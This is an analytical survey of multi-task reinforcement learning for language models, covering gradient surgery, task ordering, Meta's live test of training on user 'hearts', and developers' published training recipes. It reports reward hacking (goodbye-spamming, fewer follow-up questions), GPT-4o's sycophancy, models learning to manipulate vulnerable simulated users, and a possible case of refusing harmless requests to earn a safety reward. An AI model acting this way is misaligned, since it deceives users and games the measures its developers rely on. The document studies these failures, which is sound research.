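Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, combined a verifier that scored mathematics answers 0 or 1 with a reward model that scored responses to chat prompts. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B for two passes through each domain's data in every setup below. Chat averages can be low or negative because one of the three chat tests is scored from −100 to 100.

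| Training | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Joint | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Joint, with gradient surgery on the whole model | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Joint, with gradient surgery in each module | 60.0 | 50.6 |

A model trained with ordinary joint training scored 2.4 points below the mathematics specialist and 9.9 below the chat specialist. Raising the share of mathematics prompts to 90% did not close the gap with the mathematics specialist.

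Nearly all of the joint model's loss in chat came from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 26.2 and the chat specialist scored 57.2. On WildBench, which also uses realistic user requests, the joint model was slightly better, at 47.1 to 44.7, and on creative writing it was one point worse. Joint training may therefore have changed something that AlpacaEval 2 penalises heavily, such as response length, without making the model worse at conversation in general.

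Cai and colleagues looked for a cause in the gradients. They found that the gradients for mathematics and chat often had a negative dot product, so improving one task would harm the other. *Gradient surgery*, an older method, removes the conflicting part before adding the gradients:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each task, g_i and g_j.
2. If g_i · g_j is negative, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.
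3. Do the same for g_j, using the original g_i.
4. Add the results.

In a made-up example, the gradient is (1, 0) for mathematics and (−3, 4) for chat. Their sum is (−2, 4). A small step in that direction changes mathematics in proportion to −2 and chat in proportion to +22, so mathematics gets worse because the chat gradient is larger. Surgery changes the gradients to (0.64, 0.48) and (0, 4), which add up to (0.64, 4.48). The changes are now proportional to +0.64 for mathematics and +16 for chat, so both improve, though chat improves more slowly than before.

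The modular version runs this check separately in each part of the network, such as the attention block of a particular layer. Two tasks may agree in one module and conflict in another, so a check on the whole gradient can miss the conflict or alter modules that have none. Compared with ordinary joint training, modular surgery raised the average over all tests from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen and from 25.9 to 30.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Whole-gradient surgery reached 44.2 and 30.1, so most of the gain did not depend on working by module. Modular surgery had a larger advantage when instruction following was added to the training mixture. On Llama, the average was then 27.3 with joint training, 30.3 with whole-gradient surgery and 32.6 with modular surgery.

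The projections took 163 seconds of a roughly 30-hour run, but the method needs extra memory to store a gradient for each task.

### An independent test of gradient surgery

In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested modular gradient surgery on two newer models. They trained on 7,500 examples each of mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. The averages below give the four domains equal weight.

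| Method | 30B average | 30B code | 8B average | 8B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.8 | 33.1 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| Joint GRPO | 43.0 | 26.0 | 35.1 | 21.2 |
| Joint GRPO with a small KL penalty | 43.1 | 25.4 | 37.0 | 22.5 |
| Modular gradient surgery | 45.6 | 38.6 | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| OSOL | 48.2 | 45.3 | 37.4 | 21.7 |

Joint GRPO made the larger model worse at coding than before training, and surgery prevented this. On the smaller model, surgery did worse than ordinary joint training and cut the coding score to half of what it was before training. The gains Cai and colleagues report therefore don't hold for every model and mixture.

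Lin and colleagues argue that comparing gradients at a single moment, as gradient surgery does, misses the damage that conflict causes over successive updates. For example, an update for chat may lower the probability of a token, and the next update may raise it again. Their method, OSOL, chooses one domain to lead each update and gives it more weight. It then finds the tokens in that domain's responses whose probability fell in the previous update, and discourages the new update from raising it again.

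OSOL had the best average on both models, but on the smaller one it beat the KL penalty by only 0.35 points. It was also sensitive to the domain weights. When Lin and colleagues kept the token correction but weighted all domains equally, the smaller model's average fell to 18.2, lower than before training. Their evidence for the mechanism is modest. The amount of reversal between updates correlated with later damage at 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69).

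Another remedy in their comparison is *curvature-guided policy optimization*, which is unrelated to Meta's method despite sharing the abbreviation CGPO. It updates the model on one domain at a time, in random order, so that each domain's gradient accounts for the changes just made for the others (*Harmony in Diversity*, 2026). It averaged 45.3 on the larger model and 35.3 on the smaller one.

### Large gradients without large gains

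Tasks can also interfere when their gradients point in compatible directions but differ greatly in size, because the task with the larger gradient then largely determines how the shared parameters change. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured this in joint GRPO runs on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

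Wu and colleagues measured gradient size by splitting each batch in half, computing a gradient from each half and taking the dot product of the two. Noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average, whereas it always adds to the squared length of a single-batch gradient. To save computation, they did this only for the last attention block.

In a mixture of coding, arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and financial questions, the squared gradient for coding was up to 15 times that for mathematics. In a second mixture, the squared gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that for two sets of harder problems. Since √33 is about 5.7, arithmetic trained as if its learning rate were up to 5.7 times as high as theirs.

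This would make sense if the tasks with large gradients were also improving fastest. To check, Wu and colleagues defined a task's learning gain at step t as its average reward over the next s steps minus its average over the previous s. Coding had one of the lowest gains despite its large gradients. Arithmetic had the lowest gain in the second half of its run, when the model could already solve most of the problems.

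Another experiment sampled more prompts from tasks with larger gradients. The average test score fell in five of the six combinations of model and mixture, which suggests that large gradients did not mark the best opportunities to learn. For Qwen 7B, the score fell from 61.97 to 60.48 on the first mixture and from 69.67 to 66.00 on the second.

This is good evidence that gradient size is a bad guide to where training is most useful. It isn't direct evidence that joint training does harm, because Wu and colleagues did not train single-task models for comparison or test a correction. The result also shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not make gradients equal across tasks. The imbalance appeared even though they used GRPO with this division and scored every task with the same three values: 0 for a badly formatted answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 1 for a right one.

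Without that division, the type of reward can also matter. *GoLongRL* (2026) derives that a task's gradient grows with the variance of the rewards for each prompt, and concludes that graded scores can dominate 0-or-1 rewards. But for a given mean, a 0-or-1 reward has the highest variance possible for a score between 0 and 1, so graded scores will dominate only if the 0-or-1 tasks have many prompts that the policy gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

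Developers can correct for imbalance by changing task weights during training. *Harmony in Diversity* describes one such method, MT-GRPO, which adjusts the weights to improve whichever task is doing worst.

### The order of tasks

Sequential training avoids conflicts within a batch, but a later stage can undo some of an earlier stage's gains. In the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score from 47.9 to 41.0. Training on chat after mathematics lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points, but the model learned chat less well and ended 9.6 points below the chat specialist. Cai and colleagues attribute this to lower *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Training on mathematics usually reduced entropy, which left the policy with less variety to explore in the chat stage.

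They recommend training on chat first, but their results for Llama support starting with mathematics. Llama's chat score was 31.0 when mathematics came first and −0.1 when chat did. The length of each stage also mattered. When Qwen trained on chat for four passes instead of two before mathematics, it scored 61.6 on mathematics and 47.2 on chat, close to the scores of both specialists.

Some apparent forgetting may be a loss of answer format. When Cai and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in the mathematics stage, the mathematics score dropped sharply during the chat stage. When they also required the reasoning and the answer to appear in a fixed format, the score stayed stable. Meta's PPO run may have collapsed on zero-shot coding for a similar reason.

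Format is less likely to explain a result in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking in stages on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in the order used by an earlier project, Omni-Thinker. (NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade also trains in stages.) Each row shows the scores on all four tests after one stage.

| Stage just finished | Code test | Math test | Question-answering test | Creative-writing test |
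|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Code | 52.67 | 59.63 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| 2. Math | 50.69 | 66.49 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| 3. Question answering | 50.99 | 59.90 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| 4. Creative writing | 50.47 | 57.66 | 62.34 | 86.52 |

The last two stages erased the entire gain from the mathematics stage but barely changed the other skills. A short final round of mathematics training brought the score back to 66.04 with little effect on the other domains. The skill was evidently easy to recover, and this fix is simpler than the protected updates in CARE-RL.

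During joint training on the same domains, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular, so a check on the whole gradient would have found almost no conflict. Ding and colleagues explain the damage by expanding the mathematics loss around the end of the mathematics stage. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss changes by about

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of the mathematics loss and H describes its curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. After training on mathematics, g is close to zero, so the first term is small. The second can still be large if δ points in a direction in which the loss rises steeply.

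To test this, they undid selected changes from the question-answering stage in components that both domains use. With a budget of 9.8%, this recovered 57.4% of the lost mathematics accuracy, or about 3.8 points, without any training. Curvature along the selected direction was also four to seven times higher than along comparable random directions.

### When interference appears

*To Mix or To Merge* found that mathematics, coding and science helped one another, while the clearest conflict in Cai and colleagues' experiments was between mathematics and chat. But reasoning tasks can also harm one another. Question answering, which is also a reasoning task, damaged mathematics more than creative writing did. Ding and colleagues found that question answering and mathematics share about half of their most active neurons, while creative writing shares less than a third with any other domain. Tasks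 that rely on the same parts of a network may therefore affect each other more, for better or worse.

Using verifiers for some tasks and a reward model for chat seems to make interference between tasks more likely, but none of these experiments isolated the effect of mixing them. A direct test would compare two training runs on the same prompts that differ only in how chat is scored. Using only verifiers doesn't rule out interference either, since gradient sizes differ greatly between rule-scored tasks.

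Model size doesn't explain the disagreement. The experiment that found little interference used a model with 4 billion parameters, while joint training damaged coding performance in one with 30 billion. The studies also used different data, and none tested a range of sizes with everything else fixed, so it is still unknown whether interference fades in much larger models.

The preparation before reinforcement learning could matter more. *To Mix or To Merge* first fine-tuned its model on 14 million examples, about 30% of them chat, so the model could already handle every domain's format. Cai and colleagues had no comparable stage. Tasks may also interfere less during reinforcement learning than during fine-tuning. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that this happens under GRPO because the advantages in each group add up to zero, which cancels the part of the gradient common to all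 the responses.

Sometimes tasks conflict because they share a setting, rather than because they share parameters. In *Block-R1*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026) studied diffusion language models, which generate text in blocks of several tokens at once. Different tasks worked best with different block sizes, and joint training with a single size could leave a model worse than before training. CGPO addresses the same kind of problem by setting a separate KL limit and sample count for each task.

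None of these experiments measured the conflict between answering harmless requests and refusing dangerous ones, which is the conflict that matters most for a chat assistant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to avoid it, which is to train one expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation and another in reasoning and agent tasks, then distill both into one model. Adding a chat reward model and a safety reward to the five domains of *To Mix or To Merge* would show whether training the experts separately justifies the extra GPU hours.

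## A live test on users of Meta's assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested them on users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, to compare them. Benchmarks, judges and hired annotators are only substitutes for such users. Several of the researchers had also worked on CGPO, and they used a variant of it with three tasks: helpfulness, safety, and writing responses that users mark with a heart.

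### Predicting which responses get a heart

Users of Meta AI can press and hold on a response to leave a heart. They do this on about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation on a warm note. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. If a user's heart ratio on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings.

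Their heart model, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, takes up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest response will get a heart. They trained it on a million responses from real conversations, each labeled 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not. A random sample of that size would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the number to 100,000. This inflates the model's estimates, so they are useful for comparing responses but not as actual rates.

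The model had an AUROC of 0.85 on later conversations, meaning that it scored a response that received a heart above one that did not 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so a model could do well just by giving higher scores when the user had said thank you. Policy training needs a model that can compare responses to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn this from labels on single responses. They took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one random response from each pair and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than the real problem because each prompt was equally likely to keep its good or its bad response, so the prompt didn't help predict the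 label. On Meta AI, the conversation before a response strongly predicts whether the user will give it a heart.

The heart model also penalises valid refusals, because its labels record only users' reactions. People rarely leave a heart when an assistant refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. Han and colleagues tried filtering out these examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on the safety reward to correct the bias.

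That correction can only be indirect, because the safety reward model scores only responses to the safety prompts. If a request in the heart task calls for a refusal, the heart model alone scores the response, and it tends to score compliance above refusal. The policy would have to apply what it learned about refusing from the safety prompts to these requests.

### The three tasks and their weights

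| Task | Prompts | Reward model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Instructions and reasoning problems, from annotators and users | 70B model trained on annotators' preferences | 0.7 |
| Safety | Adversarial prompts | 8B model trained on annotators' safety judgments | 0.3 |
| Hearts | Prompts from users | 8B heart model | 0, 0.1 or 0.3 |

Han and colleagues call this combination "linear mixing", but it is a routed reward with task weights, not a blended one. They describe no judges that could reject a response, so the experiment tests CGPO's separation of tasks without its constraints.

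For this test, the CRRAFT optimizer trained on the best of four responses to each prompt. Training each version took one to two days on 256 H100 GPUs. Meta then ran an *A/B test*, in which it randomly assigned users to the baseline (no weight on hearts), the moderate version (0.1) or the aggressive version (0.3). Each version received at least a million prompts.

### More hearts, less helpfulness

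| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative to baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average heart-model score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart rate is the only measure of users' approval here. The scores, violations and false refusals come from fixed sets of prompts.

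The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger than for the 9.7% one. A million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts at the baseline rate, so the moderate version gained about 100 and the aggressive version about 280. Han and colleagues report p = 0.034 for the smaller increase and a p-value of about four in a billion for the larger. They treat every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users rather than individual prompts, and one user can leave many hearts. If this made the variance of the difference just 17% larger, the moderate result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The aggressive result would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

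The heart model predicted these gains fairly well. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and both figures lie within the 95% confidence intervals for the live increases. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained to attract hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live changes in heart rate. Real users did leave more hearts, so the policy did not just learn to exploit errors in the heart model.

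Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The differences of 0.07 and 0.25 points are more informative, since under the Bradley–Terry formula they correspond to annotators preferring the baseline's response about 52% and 56% of the time. The loss is modest, but it doesn't fit the paper's claim that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

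Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight on hearts did not increase them further. Han and colleagues don't give the number of test prompts, but if they used 1,000 per version, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### "Bye! Sending love!"

In the heart model's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the policy learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye after each message. In another example, the higher-scoring response to a user's greeting was to say it had been nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day.

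The word "bye" can account for only a little of the increase in hearts. If an extra 2.1% of responses contain it and each is twice as likely to get a heart, the overall rate rises by about 2%, not 28%. Much of the rest may come from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading responses and using a sentiment classifier. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. Response length hardly changed.

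Counting "bye" understates how often the policy gave responses likely to end the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The baseline asks what is on their mind, while the response with the higher heart score offers a list of resources instead. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version showed a similar drop in questions and said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline.

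The reward model in this test predicted hearts well, but hearts were a poor measure of what Meta wanted. This differs from Meta's earlier work, where the reward model misjudged quality and gave high scores to wrong sums and broken programs. A more accurate heart model would not fix the failure in this test, and might even train the policy to time its goodbyes more precisely.

Hearts are also a narrow measure. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and they expected it to improve only tone and style. The gain in hearts would also have little effect on retention. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% if the retention study's heart ratio means hearts per message and if hearts cause people to stay.

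A higher average rate of heart reactions can also hide manipulation or deception of a minority of users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes experiments with simulated users in which models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get positive feedback, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

### Why separate prompts did not prevent the trade-off

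Xu and colleagues expected that separating tasks would avoid compromises between goals. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, each reward model had its own prompts, yet helpfulness still fell as the weight on hearts rose. They attribute this to a fixed training budget. If each goal's share of that budget is proportional to its weight, helpfulness gets 70% in the baseline, 64% in the moderate version and 54% in the aggressive one.

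The tasks may also have interfered through the parameters they share, for example if the model learned to close conversations and began doing so on the helpfulness prompts too. Meta could separate the two explanations by training the aggressive version until the helpfulness task had received as much training as in the baseline. Any remaining loss would point to interference. Han and colleagues had found that hearts correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety, yet the clearest loss was in helpfulness. The correlation between two rewards is evidently not enough to predict whether training on one will reduce the other.

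Using separate prompts may even have made the goodbyes worse. When the policy said "bye" to a user who had typed gibberish, no helpfulness model scored that response. A blended reward would have included a helpfulness score, which might have outweighed the extra chance of a heart. Meta's test can't show whether this would have worked, because all three versions used routing and none was trained with a blended reward or a pooled reward model. The results show how much weight to give hearts under routing, but not whether routing is better than another design.

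Han and colleagues suggest fixing this with a constraint that rewards the policy for a response likely to get a heart only if the response also has a high helpfulness score. They expect the helpfulness model to score "bye" high when a user is leaving and low when it is out of place. The constraint would restore the part of CGPO that their experiment left out, with a reward model acting as the judge. A single threshold would be hard to choose because helpfulness scores for different prompts are not comparable, but developers could instead require a response to score at least as well as the starting model's response to the same prompt. The constraint would not return any of the training budget to the helpfulness task, so it might stop the unwanted goodbyes without removing the whole trade-off.

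### Other attempts to train on users' reactions

OpenAI had a similar problem a few months before Han's paper appeared. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behavior. Small A/B tests had gone well, and the company released the update although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It began to withdraw the update within days. A live test that counts approval can't detect a model that wins it in the wrong way. Meta's test has the same weakness because hearts were both the training reward and the measure of success.

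Later work at Meta moved away from training directly on reactions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model for the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict five user signals, including hearts, and concluded that these models were "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL". Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, and skipped it when the assistant asked a clarifying question. Both habits would push a policy in the direction Han and colleagues observed. The predictions also reflected the type of conversation and the user's earlier mood instead of the quality of the latest response, which is the risk of learning from labels on single responses.

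Nie and colleagues kept only two of the signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, and used them as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, from which they chose fine-tuning examples. Their main reward came from annotators' preferences, but it could also be wrong. In one release, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old one's on 70.7% of user prompts, yet activity per engaged user fell by 2.9% in the live test. They now recommend keeping this rate below 65%. However, a later version reached 68.1% and increased activity by 11.2%, so the limit is at best a rough guide.

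*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) keeps user signals as the reward but combines many of them. The researchers work mainly at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Their model predicts 39 signals, such as whether the user will gain an insight, complain or return within days. They score each response with a weighted sum of 26 of these, rather than using a separate set of prompts for hearts.

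In simulated conversations, rewarding only longer user messages increased signs of distress by 2.4 percentage points. Rewarding signs of a good relationship, such as agreement and appreciation, raised predicted retention but made users write less. Rewarding the sum of 26 signals raised appreciation and positive emotion without significantly changing distress. Zhu and colleagues also report that a policy trained with this sum retained more users in a live A/B test, but Meta was testing its own product, and they did not compare the sum with separate tasks.

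They used the weighted sum to pick better and worse responses, then trained the live policy on those pairs with a method like DPO rather than with online reinforcement learning. When they optimised the same sum with GRPO in a simulated comparison, the average response grew from 116 to 253 words with little useful content added, and users agreed less and showed less insight.

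## What developers' published recipes show

The technical reports that developers publish on how they trained their language models describe larger models and wider mixtures of tasks than most experiments do, and they show which reward designs developers were willing to rely on. From 2024 to 2026, most of these developers divided tasks by whether a program can check the answer. Few trained a separate reward model for each task.

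### One reward model for Llama 3

For the public Llama 3 models (2024), the largest of which has 405 billion parameters, Meta replaced Llama 2's two reward models with one, which it trained on preference data for many kinds of task. Meta also tested CGPO, which uses several reward models, on Llama 3 models, and used a variant of it in its test on users.

Meta also used no online reinforcement learning in its final recipe. In each of six rounds, a recent policy wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked the best one, a method called best-of-N sampling that Meta calls *rejection sampling*. Meta fine-tuned the model on these responses and other data, then trained it with DPO on annotators' preferences. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and gave better results, especially at following precise instructions.

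General English made up 82% of the preference data, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Outside the reward model, Meta added checks for particular tasks:

- For code, a parser and a style checker examined each synthetic solution, and unit tests written by the model ran it. When a solution failed, the model saw the errors and tried again. About 20% of solutions were wrong at first but right after revision.
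- For mathematics, Meta kept solutions that reached the correct answer. It also trained reward models to find wrong intermediate steps, and used them to filter the training data.
- For other languages, a check removed responses in the wrong language or script before the reward model chose among the rest.
- For tool use, Meta discarded synthetic examples with calls that would not run. It did no rejection sampling here, because this had not improved its test results.

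Llama 3 therefore had specialised reward models for mathematics, but they selected training examples and never scored the policy during reinforcement learning. The language check comes closest to CGPO, because a judge rejects some responses and a reward model ranks the rest.

One of the code filters was so strict that it lowered benchmark scores. An earlier version of Llama 3 gave each response one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only responses with both points. Scores fell mainly because this removed too many of the hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest responses until they passed. All-or-nothing scoring carries a similar risk in reinforcement learning.

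Meta also compared the reward model's ratings of training examples with those of a Llama 3 judge. The ratings often differed, and keeping every example that either one rated highly gave the best *recall*, the share of good examples found. This is weak evidence for combining them, because adding one model's selections to the other's can never lower recall. It can also let in more bad examples, which recall doesn't measure.

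### DeepSeek-R1 and the late arrival of preferences

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes routing rewards during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used rules wherever they could check a response, and a single reward model for everything else. If a question had a free-text reference answer, the model checked whether the response matched it. For creative writing and other prompts without a reference, it assessed the response directly.

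*Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report on a medical model, describes the same division. Its rules cover diagnosis as well as mathematics and code, because medical textbooks and case histories can supply the correct answers. A reward model handles questions with uncertain answers, and the developers trained it partly on preferences from experts in different fields.

DeepSeek-R1 added a second reward model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe one for helpfulness and one for safety, which differ in almost every respect:

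| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of responses | 106,000 prompts with labeled responses |
| Label | Which response DeepSeek-V3 preferred | Safe or unsafe |
| What it reads | The final answer only | The reasoning and the final answer |

These differences suggest that separate reward models are useful partly because they can score different parts of an assistant's output, apart from any concern about capacity or conflicting labels. An assistant's private reasoning may be clumsy without making its answer less helpful, so the helpfulness model scores only the answer. The reasoning could contain dangerous instructions, so the safety model scores it too. A pooled model could learn to ignore the reasoning on some prompts, but leaving the reasoning out of a separate helpfulness model's input guarantees that it doesn't affect the helpfulness score.

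DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and that dataset determined which reward model scored the response. The paper writes the total as a sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and a language reward, which looks like a blend. In practice the first two apply to different prompts:

R(x, a) = rule-based reward + language reward, for reasoning prompts
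R(x, a) = helpfulness or safety score + format reward + language reward, for general prompts

The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the intended language. Without it, the policy tended to mix languages. Because this reward is added to the others, a policy can make up for some mixed language with a better score elsewhere. In CGPO, a similar requirement would be a constraint. When Guo and colleagues tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly reduced coding performance.

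DeepSeek-R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, with a round of fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples between them. The first stage rewarded reasoning and consistent language. The second ran for 1,700 steps and used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues kept this part short because longer training on the reward models could lead to reward hacking. In the example they published, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

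This resembles Meta's PPO run, where a reward model's score also failed to protect coding skill. Stopping after 400 steps is a crude version of the stopping points that Moskovitz and colleagues looked for, and it protects only against errors that would appear later. The published curve doesn't show whether the policy was also getting rule-based rewards for code. If it was, interference between tasks caused the damage, but if not, the policy may have lost a skill that nothing rewarded.

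The scores before and after each stage give some idea of what the preference rewards contributed:

| Test | Before first RL stage | After first RL stage | Before second RL stage | After second RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user questions) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
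| AIME 2024 (math) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The first stage raised mathematics scores by 15 points but had little effect on chat. The second raised scores on the two chat tests by 25.5 and 16.7 points. Rule-based rewards had done little for chat before, so the 400 steps with reward models probably account for most of this gain. These steps did not reduce the scores for mathematics or code.

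The chat tests may overstate the gains. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the helpfulness model's training pairs using the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, and a version of GPT-4 judges the responses in both chat tests. The policy may have learned to produce responses that language models rate highly when given that kind of prompt. Human votes are somewhat reassuring, since DeepSeek-R1 shared first place on the public site Chatbot Arena in January 2025, in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. But the votes don't show how much the last stage contributed.

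The safety reward may have weaknesses too. If a harmless request ends up in the safety dataset, the policy can earn the reward by refusing it, a problem that CGPO's false-refusal judge is meant to prevent. The safety model is also a plain classifier, and plain classifiers gave a weaker training signal in Dai and colleagues' experiments.

### More than 20 tasks with three kinds of reward

Alibaba also trained its Qwen3 models on reasoning before general tasks. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the reasoning stage used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's AIME'24 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1. Alibaba then fine-tuned the model to answer with or without extended reasoning, and followed this with reinforcement learning on general tasks.

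The general stage had more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria, but the rewards came in only three kinds:

1. **Rules** checked whether responses followed instructions and kept to the required format.
2. **A judge with a reference answer** scored responses that rules would have marked down for being correct in an unexpected form. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model.
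3. **A reward model without a reference answer**, trained on human preferences, scored open-ended responses for qualities such as helpfulness and engagement.

Using an older model to judge a stronger one is reasonable because comparing a response with a reference answer is easier than solving the problem. But the judge could underrate a correct response that differs from the reference and overrate a wrong one with similar wording.

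For tasks that involve tools, the policy carried out whole sequences of actions and got feedback from running them. When it had to answer from retrieved documents, additional rewards encouraged accuracy. The same few scorers could cover twenty tasks with different criteria, because developers can change a judge's instructions or a verifier's rules for each task.

The general stage does not seem to have harmed the largest model's mathematics. The model's final AIME'24 score was 85.7, up from 85.1 before the two later stages. This is a single test with 30 problems, and the rise is far too small to show that general training helped.

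Alibaba used this four-stage process only for its largest models. It trained six smaller ones by distillation, first off-policy and then on-policy. In preliminary experiments, distillation gave better results than the four-stage process with a tenth of the GPU hours. A developer of small models may therefore need no task-specific rewards if a suitable teacher model exists.

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) extends the approach to models that also take images. The tasks include describing pictures, extracting text from documents and reading clocks. Rules score those with clear answers, and a judge with a reference answer scores the others. Alibaba also wanted this stage to correct false assumptions that the model had picked up in fine-tuning. Ordinary prompts rarely triggered these errors, and even a well-designed reward can't correct a mistake that the policy almost never makes in training.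 Alibaba therefore collected prompts that did trigger them.

Tencent used many more scorers for its 2025 model Hunyuan-A13B. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) lists 16 sub-topics and more than 30 scoring services. For factual questions about a text, one model checks that the response is consistent with the known answer, while another compares open-ended responses with a reference. For tasks with long documents, an additional reward model checks for invented facts. For complex instructions, one tool extracts each requirement and checks it, alongside more general critics and reward models.

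Tencent's recipe is the closest of these to Meta's mixture of judges in scale. It gives the judge a reference answer for creative writing, even though a very different response could be just as good. The reference helps keep scores stable, but it may also teach the policy to write more like whoever supplied it.

### Olmo 3, from preference pairs to verifiers

*Olmo* is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which publishes the models with their training data and code. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training its reasoning models in three stages: fine-tuning on 2.3 million examples, DPO on 200,000 pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 100,000 prompts. The last stage covers mathematics, code, instruction following and chat together. Verifiers score the tasks that have checkable answers, and a language-model judge scores the rest.

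In the DPO stage, Ai2 did not use a reward model or a judge. For every prompt, it took the preferred response from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. The method relies on the larger model usually giving the better response. Ai2 had found that further fine-tuning on the larger model's responses made Olmo worse, but training Olmo to prefer those responses to much poorer ones still helped.

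This gives the same kind of preference signal for every task, while the next stage gives each task a suitable reward. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage show the difference:

| Test | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
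| IFBench (precise instructions) | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
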